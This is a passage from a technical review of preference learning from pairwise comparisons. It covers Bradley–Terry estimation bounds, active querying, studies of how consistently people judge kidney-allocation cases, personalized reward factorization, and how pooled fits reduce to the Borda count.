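| 0.1 | (1.06, −1.06) | 0.89 |
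| 0.01 | (1.96, −1.96) | 0.98 |

All three put A first, but the analyst's choice of λ determines how confident the prediction is. Li and Xu make the general point that while some θ still fits every answer, the penalty mostly determines how long the estimate is in that direction. When λ is very small, the estimate points in nearly the same direction as the support vector machine's weight vector.

Zhu and colleagues instead confine θ to a ball of fixed radius. Li and Xu favour the Firth correction, which adds half the log-determinant of the information matrix (a measure of how precisely the answers determine the weights) to the log-likelihood. The correction gives a finite estimate whenever the feature differences span all dimensions. In their simulations, it was more stable than plain maximum likelihood in small samples, but the function to optimize is generally no longer concave.

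Inconsistent answers help in estimating the weight vector's length but make its direction harder to estimate. Chardon and colleagues cite a result for Gaussian noise in which, ignoring logarithms, the error in direction scales as √(d/(Bn)) and the error in length as B^(3/2)√(d/n). A decisive voter's ranking is therefore easy to learn, since it depends only on direction, but it is hard to tell how decisive the voter is.

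### Predicting answers and recovering weights

A learner can predict a voter's choices well without knowing the weights. Suppose a noise-free voter ranks A over B over C. Any weights with θ₁ > θ₂ > 0, including (2, 1) and (200, 1), predict all three comparisons correctly, but they can rank new candidates differently. An answer at (0, 3), with three times as much summary as B, beats A under (2, 1) and loses to A under (200, 1).

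Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study prediction and estimation separately. They measure prediction error as the probability that the estimated weights order a random pair differently from the true weights, and estimation error as the distance between the two weight vectors. To fix the scale, they assume the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and that features lie between 0 and 1. They begin with passive learning, where pairs are drawn at random from a distribution the learner does not control.

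Their first theorem covers prediction without noise. Each answer shows on which side of a hyperplane z_i lies, so the task is to learn a half-space, a problem with a known solution. To get prediction error below ε with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs on the order of

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

comparisons, whatever the distribution of pairs. For ten features and ε = δ = 0.05, that is 260 times a constant.

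Noise removes this guarantee. The second theorem applies to any noise whose distribution function F is continuous at zero, which includes Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller. The proof uses a source that supplies only pairs of nearly identical candidates, so the answers are almost coin tosses and the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially in 1/ε. If one candidate's utility is 0.01 higher, a Bradley–Terry voter picks that candidate 50.25% of the time, and it takes about 108,000 answers to be 95% sure that the majority favors that candidate. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the error measure counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, including pairs like these, where the wrong order loses the voter almost no utility.

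Prediction becomes feasible again when near-ties are rare. In their fourth theorem, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik show that a polynomial number of comparisons is enough under both standard noise models if the distribution of pairs is well spread, with bounded density and thin tails.

Recovering the weights can fail even without noise. In the counterexample, one candidate in every pair scores higher on all features. Since no weight is negative, the voter always picks that candidate, and the answers contain no information about the weights. The theorem shows only that some distributions of pairs make recovery impossible.

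Noise in a voter's choices can help a learner estimate the weights. Suppose a Bradley–Terry voter has weights (0.7, 0.3). The voter picks a candidate 67% of the time if it leads by one unit of the first feature and ties on the second, and 57% of the time if it leads by one unit of the second feature and ties on the first. Without noise, both rates would be 100%. The learner can infer the size of the utility gap from how often the voter picks the lower-utility candidate, provided that the learner knows the noise distribution. If it assumes the wrong distribution, its estimated gaps will be wrong too.

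### Measuring error on the pairs compared

Zhu and colleagues use this information to bound the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate under Bradley–Terry. When the feature differences span all d dimensions, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_\Sigma \le C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top$$

Here θ* is the true weight vector and C is a constant. The norm on the left is the covariance norm, where ‖v‖²_Σ is the average of ⟨v, z_i⟩² over the comparisons. The left-hand side is therefore the root-mean-square error in the utility gaps of the pairs the voter compared.

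This is why the bound does not conflict with the impossibility result. Suppose all comparisons are between candidates at (1, 1) and (1, 0), an example Zhu and colleagues use for a related point. The candidates differ only in the second feature, so the answers contain no information about the first weight, and the covariance norm ignores errors in it. To bound the ordinary distance between weight vectors, we have to divide the original bound by the square root of Σ's smallest eigenvalue, which measures how much the compared pairs vary in the least-covered direction. If that eigenvalue is near zero, the resulting bound is too large to be useful. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik extend the result to other noise distributions whose logarithm is sufficiently concave.

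The factor γ can also make the bound very weak. It equals 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), where L bounds the length of the feature vectors and B the length of the weight vector. If LB = 5, then 1/γ² is about 22,600, and the number of comparisons needed for the guarantee rises by that factor. Chardon and colleagues show that the bound is far too pessimistic for Gaussian features. Once there are enough comparisons for a finite estimate to exist, the expected log loss on new answers exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n, regardless of B. They note that for some other feature distributions, even ones with thin tails, exponential dependence on B is unavoidable.

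Even when the estimated weights have small error on the compared pairs, they can lead to a poor choice of candidate. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four candidates in which picking the one with the highest estimated utility loses at least 0.1 in expected utility, however many comparisons there are. A candidate that rarely appears in the data has an uncertain utility, and picking the highest estimate tends to select candidates whose utility is overestimated. Their remedy, pessimism, is to score each way of choosing by its lowest expected utility under any weight vector within the error bound, then use the one with the highest score. In the same example, the loss from this method shrinks like 1/√n.

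### Letting the learner choose the questions

In active learning, the learner chooses which pairs to ask about. Without noise, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik recover the weights by binary search. With two features and weights (w, 1 − w), the search for w = 0.7 goes as follows:

1. Compare (1, 0) with (0, 1). The voter picks the first, so w is above 0.5.
2. Compare (⅓, 0) with (0, 1). The utilities are 0.23 and 0.3, so the voter picks the second, and w is below 0.75.
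3. Compare (0.6, 0) with (0, 1). The utilities are 0.42 and 0.3, so the voter picks the first, and w is above 0.625.

Each question asks the voter to trade one feature against the other at a rate that splits the remaining interval in half. After ten answers the interval is about 0.001 wide.

With d features, the algorithm tracks all weight vectors consistent with the answers so far and repeats the search along each of d − 1 axes. At each step it cuts the remaining region through the middle and requests a comparison of a pair whose feature difference is perpendicular to the cut. It stops on each axis when the width is 2ε/√(d − 1). The true weights then lie in a cube, within ε of its centre. This takes on the order of d log(√d/ε) comparisons, or about 65 for ten features and ε = 0.01. Passive learning has no such guarantee for any number of comparisons.

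For noisy voters, the algorithm repeats each question many times and follows the majority. If there is no clear majority, the true weights must lie close to the current cut, so the algorithm stops searching on that axis. The theorem gives the number of answers as O(log(1/δ)/(p₀ − ½)²), where p₀ = F(ε/√(d − 1)), but this should be multiplied by the number of different questions. Under Bradley–Terry, p₀ − ½ is about ε/(4√(d − 1)), so the corrected total is of order d²/ε², apart from logarithms. This is still polynomial, as the paper concludes, but impractical. For ten features and ε = δ = 0.05, the proof's formula gives more than a million repetitions of each question.

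Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik also conclude that active learning needs fewer comparisons than passive learning under Bradley–Terry noise, but this doesn't follow from their formulas. When randomly drawn pairs cover all directions about equally, the passive bound requires only about d/ε² comparisons, fewer than the active bound. Choosing the questions does make the guarantee independent of which pairs are drawn, with or without noise.

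The algorithm also requires candidates with exactly the features it specifies. This is easy for a hypothetical flight, but for a language model it means writing a reply with a given embedding, which the paper acknowledges is difficult. Zhu and colleagues suggest a method that works with existing candidates. The learner asks about the available pair whose feature difference z the earlier comparisons cover worst, which is the pair with the largest value of zᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z, where λ is a small positive number.

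### How much coverage matters

Bounds that divide by the smallest eigenvalue treat every direction as if it were covered as poorly as the worst one. Li and Xu derive a sharper result for any fixed list of questions. If utility gaps are bounded and no question is too unlike the rest, the squared distance between estimated and true weights is about tr(Σ⁻¹)/n, up to constants and logarithms. The trace is the sum of the inverse eigenvalues, so each direction contributes according to its own coverage. Suppose 23 of 24 eigenvalues are 1 and the last is 0.01. The trace is 123, whereas 24 divided by the smallest eigenvalue is 2,400. Li and Xu also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. Maximum likelihood reaches this accuracy once the number of answers exceeds a threshold that grows at a rate between d^(3/2) and d², where d is the number of weights. For 24 weights, these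 rates give 118 and 576 answers, ignoring constants.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, connect coverage to prediction. An estimate orders two candidates correctly whenever its error in their utility gap is smaller than the gap. Accuracy therefore depends on how large the gaps are and how well the training pairs cover the kinds of pairs in the test. To check this on real data, they trained four linear rewards on frozen embeddings from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each using 10,000 comparisons from a different dataset. They tested all four on the same pairs from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, with labels from another reward model.

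| Training data | Average utility gap | Coverage of test pairs (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues point to a difference in subject matter, since HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasize safety-related comparisons while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. SHP has the smallest gaps but beats both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which fits the idea that coverage matters. The relationship is loose, though, because PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's coverage and is no less accurate. Four datasets are also too few to separate the effect of coverage from that of other differences between them.

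Most of these guarantees assume that the voter follows the model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the voter doesn't, the fitted Bradley–Terry model approaches the one whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence and averaged over pairs according to how often each appears in the data. Two researchers who ask the same voter about different pairs can therefore arrive at different weights, however many answers they collect. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when Bradley–Terry held and by 6.6 points when it didn't.

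## Whether a linear utility describes how people judge

A Bradley–Terry model with a linear utility makes four assumptions about the person who answers:

- The weights stay the same from one question, and one day, to the next.
- When the person contradicts an earlier answer, the cause is random noise.
- Features add up, so what one feature contributes depends neither on the other features nor on the rival candidate.
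- The features include everything the person cares about.

Much of the direct evidence comes from surveys about kidney transplants. Researchers describe two hypothetical patients by a few features, such as years of life gained and number of dependents, and ask who should get the only available kidney. The respondents are laypeople with no practice at such decisions, so their answers may be less settled than those of a shopper choosing between flights. An advantage of these surveys is that respondents see the features themselves, unlike readers of chatbot replies, who never see the embeddings.

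### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave people 60 comparisons in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients and features in a new order. Three had an obvious answer, and the researchers designed the other three to divide people. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people signed up and 52 answered enough questions for the analysis. These 52 departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time on the obvious comparisons and 12% to 14% of the time on the divisive ones, and only five of them never changed an answer.

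These rates make people look more consistent than they are. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will, if asked the same question twice, give two different answers 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a similar study with eight features and up to five sessions (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025). Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. These 404 departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient was better than the other on several features.

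Changed answers alone don't show that a person's weights changed, because a Bradley–Terry voter with fixed weights also changes answers. Both teams therefore fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, two logistic models of the same person agreed, on average, on 83% of all possible comparisons. When the team ran the same procedure on artificial respondents who followed one fixed rule without error, the models agreed on only 89%. So about 11 of the 17 percentage points of disagreement come from fitting a model to 60 answers. Random noise in people's answers, rather than changed weights, could explain some or all of the rest.

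In Keswani and colleagues' data, agreement between models trained on different sessions with the same person fell as the time between sessions grew. This is better evidence of drift, because random noise doesn't build up over time. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but some people changed much more than others. For the 153 people whose answers and models were both less stable than the median, a model trained on one session made more errors the further ahead it predicted. This trend was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions.

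Other participants relied more and more on their most important feature. They may have been getting tired, in which case a learner should discount their later answers, or working out what they thought, in which case it should give those answers more weight. Keswani and colleagues note that we can't tell which from the choices alone.

### Is the inconsistency noise?

In both studies, people were least consistent when the fitted utilities of the two patients were close. Bradley–Terry predicts this pattern, because under the model answers to near-ties are almost random. Keswani and colleagues, however, take it as a sign that the instability is more than random noise.

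In the same analysis, people who spread their weight over more features changed their answers more often, even at the same estimated difficulty. This is harder to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the utility gap should affect how often a person's answers change. Errors in the estimated gaps might produce some of this effect.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of inconsistent answers. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. On one comparison, they took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it.

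### Whether features add up

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States and asked them to explain their choices between kidney patients. Ten used thresholds or other non-linear transformations. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others let features interact, for example by counting dependents only if they were young. A linear model can represent both habits if it includes the right features.

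Some rules resist that remedy because they depend on the rival candidate. One participant put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means a difference of less than five years, and take three patients:

- X would gain 10 years and has two dependents.
- Y would gain 13 years and has one dependent.
- Z would gain 16 years and has none.

X beats Y and Y beats Z on dependents, because the years in each pair are close. But Z beats X by six years, so one person's rule produces a cycle. No utility function can reproduce a cycle, whatever features describe the patients. The cycle is inferred from the participant's stated rule, since the participant never faced these three patients.

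Four of the 20 also changed their minds about a feature while talking. One first said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of quality of life.

The interviews also contain evidence for the linear model. When the researchers showed participants five descriptions of how people decide, many picked the one in which each feature is given a weight and the weighted features are added up. However, none of them could give exact weights, and many confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

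Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, separate two things that "linear" runs together. They start from axioms about choice probabilities. Presentation order doesn't matter, the probabilities for a against b and b against c determine the one for a against c, and the effect of changing two features follows from the effects of changing each alone. Together with a technical condition, these imply

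$$P(a \succ b) = F\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{d} \bigl[h_i(x_{a,i}) - h_i(x_{b,i})\bigr]\Bigr)$$

where each feature i has its own curve h_i and F is a symmetric distribution function. Contributions add, but a curve can jump at a threshold or flatten out. A linear utility further requires every curve to be a straight line. Cousins and colleagues also relax the axiom about changing two features, so that one feature can alter the curves of the others.

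### Several priorities in one person

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, question whether one utility per candidate is the right starting point. They model a person who wants a decision rule, a policy that picks an outcome in every case, and who judges rules by several priorities. Each priority j has a utility u_j over whole rules and a weight ω_j. Some priorities, such as saving as many people as possible, can be evaluated case by case. But if someone wants benefits shared evenly, whom to favour in one case depends on who benefits in the others.

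Flanigan and Si prove that random utility models with one score per option, including Bradley–Terry, correspond exactly to a special case of their model in which every priority can be broken down case by case and the person is never undecided. With non-negative weights, the linear model is narrower still, because each priority concerns a single feature.

Answers to pairwise questions can hide a priority that depends on how goods are allocated together. Suppose a policy must allocate two goods, each to either a relative or a stranger, and a person gives weight 0.9 to equal shares and 0.1 to helping family. A researcher asks the person who should get the first good, without saying who gets the second. Equal shares would require giving the first good to whoever doesn't get the second. That could be either the relative or the stranger, so the two possibilities cancel and the answer reflects only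 the family priority. The same happens when the researcher asks about the second good.

The learner infers that the relative should get both. That policy scores 0.1 under the person's own weights, while an even split scores 0.95. More answers wouldn't help, because any weight on equality from 0 up to, but not including, 1 would produce the same answers, apart from how noisy they are.

The cancellation assumes that, when answering, the person treats all possible policies for the other cases alike. Someone who assumed that the relative would get the other good would reveal a concern for equality. The problem comes from asking about single cases in order to learn a policy, not from the weighted sum itself. Flanigan and Si score whole policies by adding up weighted priorities, and a linear utility could represent the person if the candidates were policies and evenness were one of their features.

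Their second departure from the standard model is indecision. Let s⁺ be the total weighted evidence for the first option and s⁻ the total for the second, and define

$$r = s^+ + s^-, \qquad \kappa = s^+ - s^-$$

The person is indifferent if r is below a threshold τ_r. They are in conflict if r is at least τ_r but |κ| is less than τ_κ r, and otherwise they prefer one option. Suppose two features each have weight 0.5. In one comparison, the first option leads by 0.8 on one feature and trails by 0.8 on the other, so r = 0.8 and κ = 0. In another, the lead and the deficit are both 0.02, so r = 0.02 and κ = 0. With both thresholds at 0.25, the person is in conflict over the first pair and indifferent about the second. A linear utility depends only on κ, so it predicts for both pairs that the person is equally likely to choose either option.

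To see whether people feel such indecision, Flanigan and Si went back to the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews. They found signs of it, such as hedging or saying that a choice was difficult, in 18 interviews, and eight people showed them in at least two of their three comparisons. But the interviewers had picked hard comparisons, so everyday questions would probably produce less hesitation.

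Indecision can also be informative. In one set of simulations with moderate thresholds, a learner that accepted "undecided" as an answer had an error of 0.014 (out of a maximum of 2) in the weights after 100 questions, compared with 0.16 for a learner that forced ordinary Bradley–Terry choices. But the simulated people reported their indecision honestly, and real people might use the option to avoid thinking.

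### How well linear models predict

Despite all this, linear models predict people's choices in the kidney data about as well as any other model researchers have tried. Cousins and colleagues used answers from two studies by Boerstler and colleagues. They trained a separate model for each person on 70% of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. Their own two-stage model transforms each feature with a learned curve, then adds up the results.

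| Model | Study One (15 people) | Study Two (40 people) | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

Logistic regression came within a point of the best model on real people and fell four points behind only on simulated people, whom the researchers had programmed to use thresholds and similar shortcuts. Cousins and colleagues separately list a Bradley–Terry model, which was 90% accurate in the first study and 78% in the second. Logistic regression on feature differences is the same model, so the gap between the two in Study Two presumably comes from the inputs or the fitting procedure rather than from linearity.

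Two things limit what can be concluded from the tie. Most of the pairs were random, and when one patient is better on most of the features that matter, any sensible rule picks that patient. There is also little room for improvement on the hardest pairs, where people depart from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Even a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would be right on those pairs only 86% to 88% of the time.

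### A few weights per user over learned features

Chatbot replies don't come with a short list of features, so the features must be learned. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses data from many users to train a neural network that gives each reply several base scores, and models each user's reward as a weighted sum of those scores. This approach is much like the reward features of Barreto and colleagues. For a new user, the method keeps the network fixed, so fitting the few weights is ordinary logistic regression. It chooses each question to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the weights as much as possible.

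With users simulated by language models, the method beat a single standard reward model after five answers. With real users, the method needed about ten answers, and people preferred the personalized replies to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. That comparison doesn't show whether the personalized replies matched individual tastes or had qualities that most users like and the default replies lacked.

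Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested that distinction in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They modeled each user's weights as a shared part plus a personal deviation, fitted both, and then set every deviation to zero to see how much accuracy dropped. They used frozen embeddings from an existing reward model and two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, that record who gave each answer.

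On Community Alignment, with 200 users and a median of 225 comparisons each, the original reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices and the new one 67%. Removing the personal deviations changed the new model's accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so the gain came from the shared weights. LoRe, an earlier factorization method, reached 61%. Its published accuracies were higher, but its developers told Eldagla and colleagues that a preprocessing bug had affected those figures. Eldagla's team also fitted deviations for 60 new users from 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons. Adding these deviations never improved on the shared weights alone, and with five comparisons it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

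The method can find personal differences when they exist. On artificial users with opposed tastes, each user's own weights predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a single shared set. When the team added an artificial preference to PRISM's embeddings, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the null result isn't due to having too little data to detect preferences of that strength.

People may still want different things from a chatbot. The embeddings came from a reward model that gives one score for everyone, so they may have kept few of the features on which people differ. The users also answered whatever comparisons the datasets contained, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues chose informative ones. *Diverging Preferences* traced many disagreements to matters of taste such as verbosity, which suggests that the differences are real even if these weights don't capture them.

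In the kidney studies, personal models seem to help. Keswani and colleagues' models of individual participants made fewer errors than a version of GPT-2 trained on all participants' answers, although the models differed in type as well as in training data.

With so few answers, a user's weights are also uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes existing methods for estimating each user's weights in isolation and treating the estimates as exact.

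### What linear directions in a network imply

Some researchers expect linear rewards on embeddings to work because of the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a neural network represents a concept, such as formality, as a direction v in the space of its internal activations. The inner product of v with a text's embedding then measures how strongly the concept is present in the text. Eldagla and colleagues rely on this premise, citing work that extracted interpretable directions from networks and work that used such directions to change a model's behaviour.

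If the hypothesis is true and a person's utility is a weighted sum of concepts, the utility is linear in the embedding x:

$$\sum_k w_k \langle v_k, x \rangle = \Bigl\langle \sum_k w_k v_k,\; x \Bigr\rangle$$

The second condition is about how people judge, so no fact about the network can establish it. A reader who enjoys jokes in casual replies and hates them in serious ones doesn't judge a reply by adding a score for humour to a score for formality. A linear reward can represent this reader only if the embedding has a direction for something like "humour in a casual reply". The network may also have no direction for something the reader cares about.

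A linear reward can predict well and still be hard to put into words. In a factorized reward, mixing the learned features and adjusting the weights to match leaves every prediction unchanged, so a single weight has no fixed meaning. The overall direction of a user's reward is well defined but hard to name. Eldagla and colleagues computed directions for named concepts from contrasting example texts, but the directions varied with the language model that had written the texts, and this effect was larger than the similarities they were trying to measure.

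### Predicting choices without describing the reasoning

A defender of linear models can accept most of this criticism and reply that the model only has to predict people's choices. For example, someone who gives accuracy strict priority over style doesn't add up scores for the two, but a linear utility can still reproduce all their choices if each is scored on a ten-point scale.

Flanigan and Si fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the simulated choices of people who, when undecided, tossed a coin, followed their most important feature or picked the candidate most like themselves. The error in the estimated weights was 14% to 24% of the maximum possible. But when they used the fitted model to choose among five random candidates, the loss was only 0.5% to 2.6% of the available utility on average, and 17% to 39% in the worst case.

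Prediction is therefore enough when the candidates resemble those in the data and an occasional bad choice does little harm. Cousins and colleagues give online recommendations as an example. Prediction is also enough for the Borda count or Copeland score, which need only each person's ranking of a given set of candidates. Averaging people's weight vectors requires more than prediction, because errors in the weights carry over into the average.

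Training a language model on a reward is also more demanding. The search for high scores tends to select replies whose reward is overestimated, so the average loss on random candidates is a poor guide to how well the reward will work in training.

Cousins and colleagues argue that a model used for medical or sentencing decisions should also follow the reasoning of the person it models. A choice between two kidney patients often has no correct answer to check against, so people have to judge the model by how it reached its decision. A weight of 0.3 per dependent would mislead them if the person being modeled cares only whether a patient has any dependents.

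## What one model fitted to many people's comparisons computes

The Bradley–Terry model describes one set of utilities with noise around it, but researchers often fit it to many people's answers together because each person gives too few to support a separate model. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) describes a study in which online workers chose between kidney patients, and one model of all their answers then helped a kidney exchange algorithm prioritise patients. If the workers disagree, no single set of utilities produced the data, so the fit can't recover one. The fit still produces a ranking, so it acts as a voting rule, which for the simplest kind of data is the Borda count.

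### How the Borda count arises

Let p(a, c) be the share of all answers to "a or c?" that favour a. Suppose people compare every pair equally often, and the utilities u can take any values. The fit maximizes the sum of p(a, c) log σ(u(a) − u(c)) over all ordered pairs. Setting the derivative with respect to u(a) to zero gives one condition per candidate:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(u(a) - u(c)) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a, c)$$

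If every voter answers every question according to a ranking, the right-hand side is a's Borda count divided by the number of voters, and the left-hand side is the model's prediction of that number. The fitted model therefore reproduces every candidate's Borda count, though its prediction for any single pair may be wrong.

This equation implies that the fitted utilities rank candidates by Borda count. Adding ½ to both sides, to count a comparison of a with itself, makes the left-hand side G(u(a)), where G(t) is the sum of σ(t − u(c)) over all candidates c. The function G is the same for every candidate and increases with t, so a higher Borda count always means a higher utility. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this equivalence in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). It still holds with a penalty on squared utilities, because the penalty only adds a positive multiple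 of u(a) to the left-hand side, which therefore still increases with u(a).

The argument needs the logistic function, since only then does the derivative reduce to observed minus predicted wins. It also needs unrestricted utilities. If utilities must be linear in d features, the fit has to satisfy only d conditions, which we can write as

$$\sum_a x_a \bigl[B(a) - \hat{B}(a)\bigr] = 0$$

where B(a) is the observed sum for candidate a and B̂(a) the predicted one. With at most d + 1 affinely independent candidates, this forces every bracket to be zero and the Borda order returns. With more candidates it may not. In the earlier example of three corners and a compromise candidate inside their triangle, the compromise has a Borda count of 6 and the corners have 5, 4 and 3, yet no weight vector can put the compromise first. A linear fit can even reverse a unanimous preference, as Ge and colleagues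 proved.

### The fit for the five voters

Answers A, B and C have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so their utilities are θ₁, θ₂ and 0, and the linear form imposes no restriction. Three voters rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The conditions for A and B are

$$\sigma(\theta_1 - \theta_2) + \sigma(\theta_1) = 1.2, \qquad \sigma(\theta_2 - \theta_1) + \sigma(\theta_2) = 1.4$$

and the solution is about (1.24, 1.55). The pooled fit ranks B, A, C, although three of the five voters prefer A to B.

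| Comparison | Share of voters | Probability under the pooled fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model places all three answers on one scale, but no placement fits all of these shares. The unanimous preference for B over C puts B far above C, while the 60% share for A over C keeps A closer to C. B therefore ends up above A. This contradicts the narrow majority for A over B, but getting that result wrong adds less error than getting either of the others wrong. Collecting more data doesn't help, since five million voters split in the same proportions would lead to the same weights.

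### The average weight vector is something else

The average of the five voters' weight vectors, (0.8, 1), also ranks B, A, C, but the agreement is a coincidence. The average depends on the vectors' exact directions as well as their lengths. If the three voters' weights were (3, 1) instead of (2, 1), their rankings would not change and the pooled fit would stay at (1.24, 1.55), but the average would become (1.4, 1), which ranks A first.

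Scaling every weight vector to length 1 therefore solves only part of the problem. The three voters cast the same ballots whether their weights are (2, 1), (3, 1) or (100, 1), but the average of the scaled vectors puts B first in the first two cases and A first in the third.

Someone who wants to maximize total utility would still want the average of the individual weight vectors. As *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* points out, a weighted sum of linear utilities is also a linear utility, whose weight vector is the weighted average of the individual ones. This target makes sense only if people's units of utility are comparable. With weights of (3, 1) for the three voters, both the majority and the total favour A over B, but the pooled fit still puts B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in general that such cases exist.

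They also give an identity that explains the difference: a candidate's Borda score is the average, over voters, of its percentile in each voter's own ranking. A candidate that a voter ranks above 70% of the others gets 0.7 from that voter, whether the voter finds it slightly or vastly better. Strong preferences therefore count for less than they would in a sum of utilities. In the researchers' example, most users of a chatbot that advises high school students about college come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, who need the information badly. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from a reply that mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.2, but the pooled fit scores that reply ln 4 ≈ 1.39 below one that leaves the grant out. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that if strong preferences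 were given more weight, a small group with extreme preferences could dominate.

One simulation had candidates numbered from 0 to 1 and two equally common kinds of voter. Below 0.8, a candidate's utility equals its number for everyone. From 0.8 upwards, one kind of voter gets twice the number and the other gets zero. Expected utility therefore always equals the number and is highest for the candidate at 1. But that candidate's average percentile is 0.55, lower than the 0.6 of the candidate at 0.5. The fitted utilities closely followed the Borda count and departed from expected utility where the two kinds of voter disagreed.

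Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that, with two candidates, no method can recover the average from the pooled answers alone. Suppose two Bradley–Terry voters both favor *b* over *a* by 0.69, so each picks *a* one time in three. If instead one voter favors *b* by 6.91 and the other favors *a* by 0.69, together they still pick *a* about one time in three, but the average lead of *b* is now 3.11. No method that uses only the pooled answers can tell these two populations apart, and other numbers can make the difference between their average leads arbitrarily large. With more candidates, some mixtures of voters become identifiable.

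Differences between instructions can have the same effect as differences between people. In the HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 52% of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 4%, and the combined model for 25%. Pooling the comparisons therefore produced a model that preferred harmful replies more often than the harmlessness model did. The experiment doesn't test the Borda equivalence, because almost any way of mixing the two criteria would give a result between those of the two separate models.

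### The choice of pairs changes the order

The equivalence assumes that people compare every pair equally often. RLHF does not guarantee this because, as Dai and Fleisig note, there is no control over which evaluators judge which replies. When some pairs are compared more often than others, the fit matches each candidate's total wins in the comparisons that included it.

Asking about some pairs less often than others can change which option wins when the model is fitted to the five voters' answers. Suppose researchers ask voters to compare B and C only a fifth as often as each of the other two pairs, and everyone answers as before. The fitted weights become about (0.71, 0.60), and A comes first. The switch happens when B and C are compared less than a third as often as each other pair. The researchers may have had no reason for asking about that pair less often.

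Merging datasets can produce stranger results. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with three candidates, here called P, Q and R:

- In the first dataset, P beats R in 6 of 10 comparisons, and R beats Q in 100 of 101.
- In the second, P again beats R in 6 of 10, and Q beats P in 100 of 101.

A model fitted to either dataset alone puts P above R. A model fitted to both together puts R above Q and Q above P, because contradicting the 12 to 8 result between P and R lowers the likelihood much less than contradicting either of the lopsided results. Noothigattu and colleagues consider this sensible, and it is if we look only at the merged data. But a company that pooled data from two countries would reverse a preference that both separate fits shared.

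Near-duplicates change the order even if every pair gets the same number of comparisons. Procaccia and colleagues construct a population of three groups of Bradley–Terry voters and compute each candidate's expected wins, counting half a win against itself:

| Candidate | Utility for 40% of voters | Utility for 30% | Utility for the other 30% | Expected wins | Expected wins after copying R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
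| P | ln 100 | ln 10 | 0 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Q | ln 10 | 0 | ln 100 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| R | 0 | ln 100 | ln 10 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

P leads at first, but adding an exact copy of R puts Q ahead. R is the opponent against which Q does best (64%) and P does worst (45%), so a second R helps Q more. This matters in practice because language models often produce several replies that differ by little more than a synonym. Someone who controls the pool of replies could also add copies on purpose.

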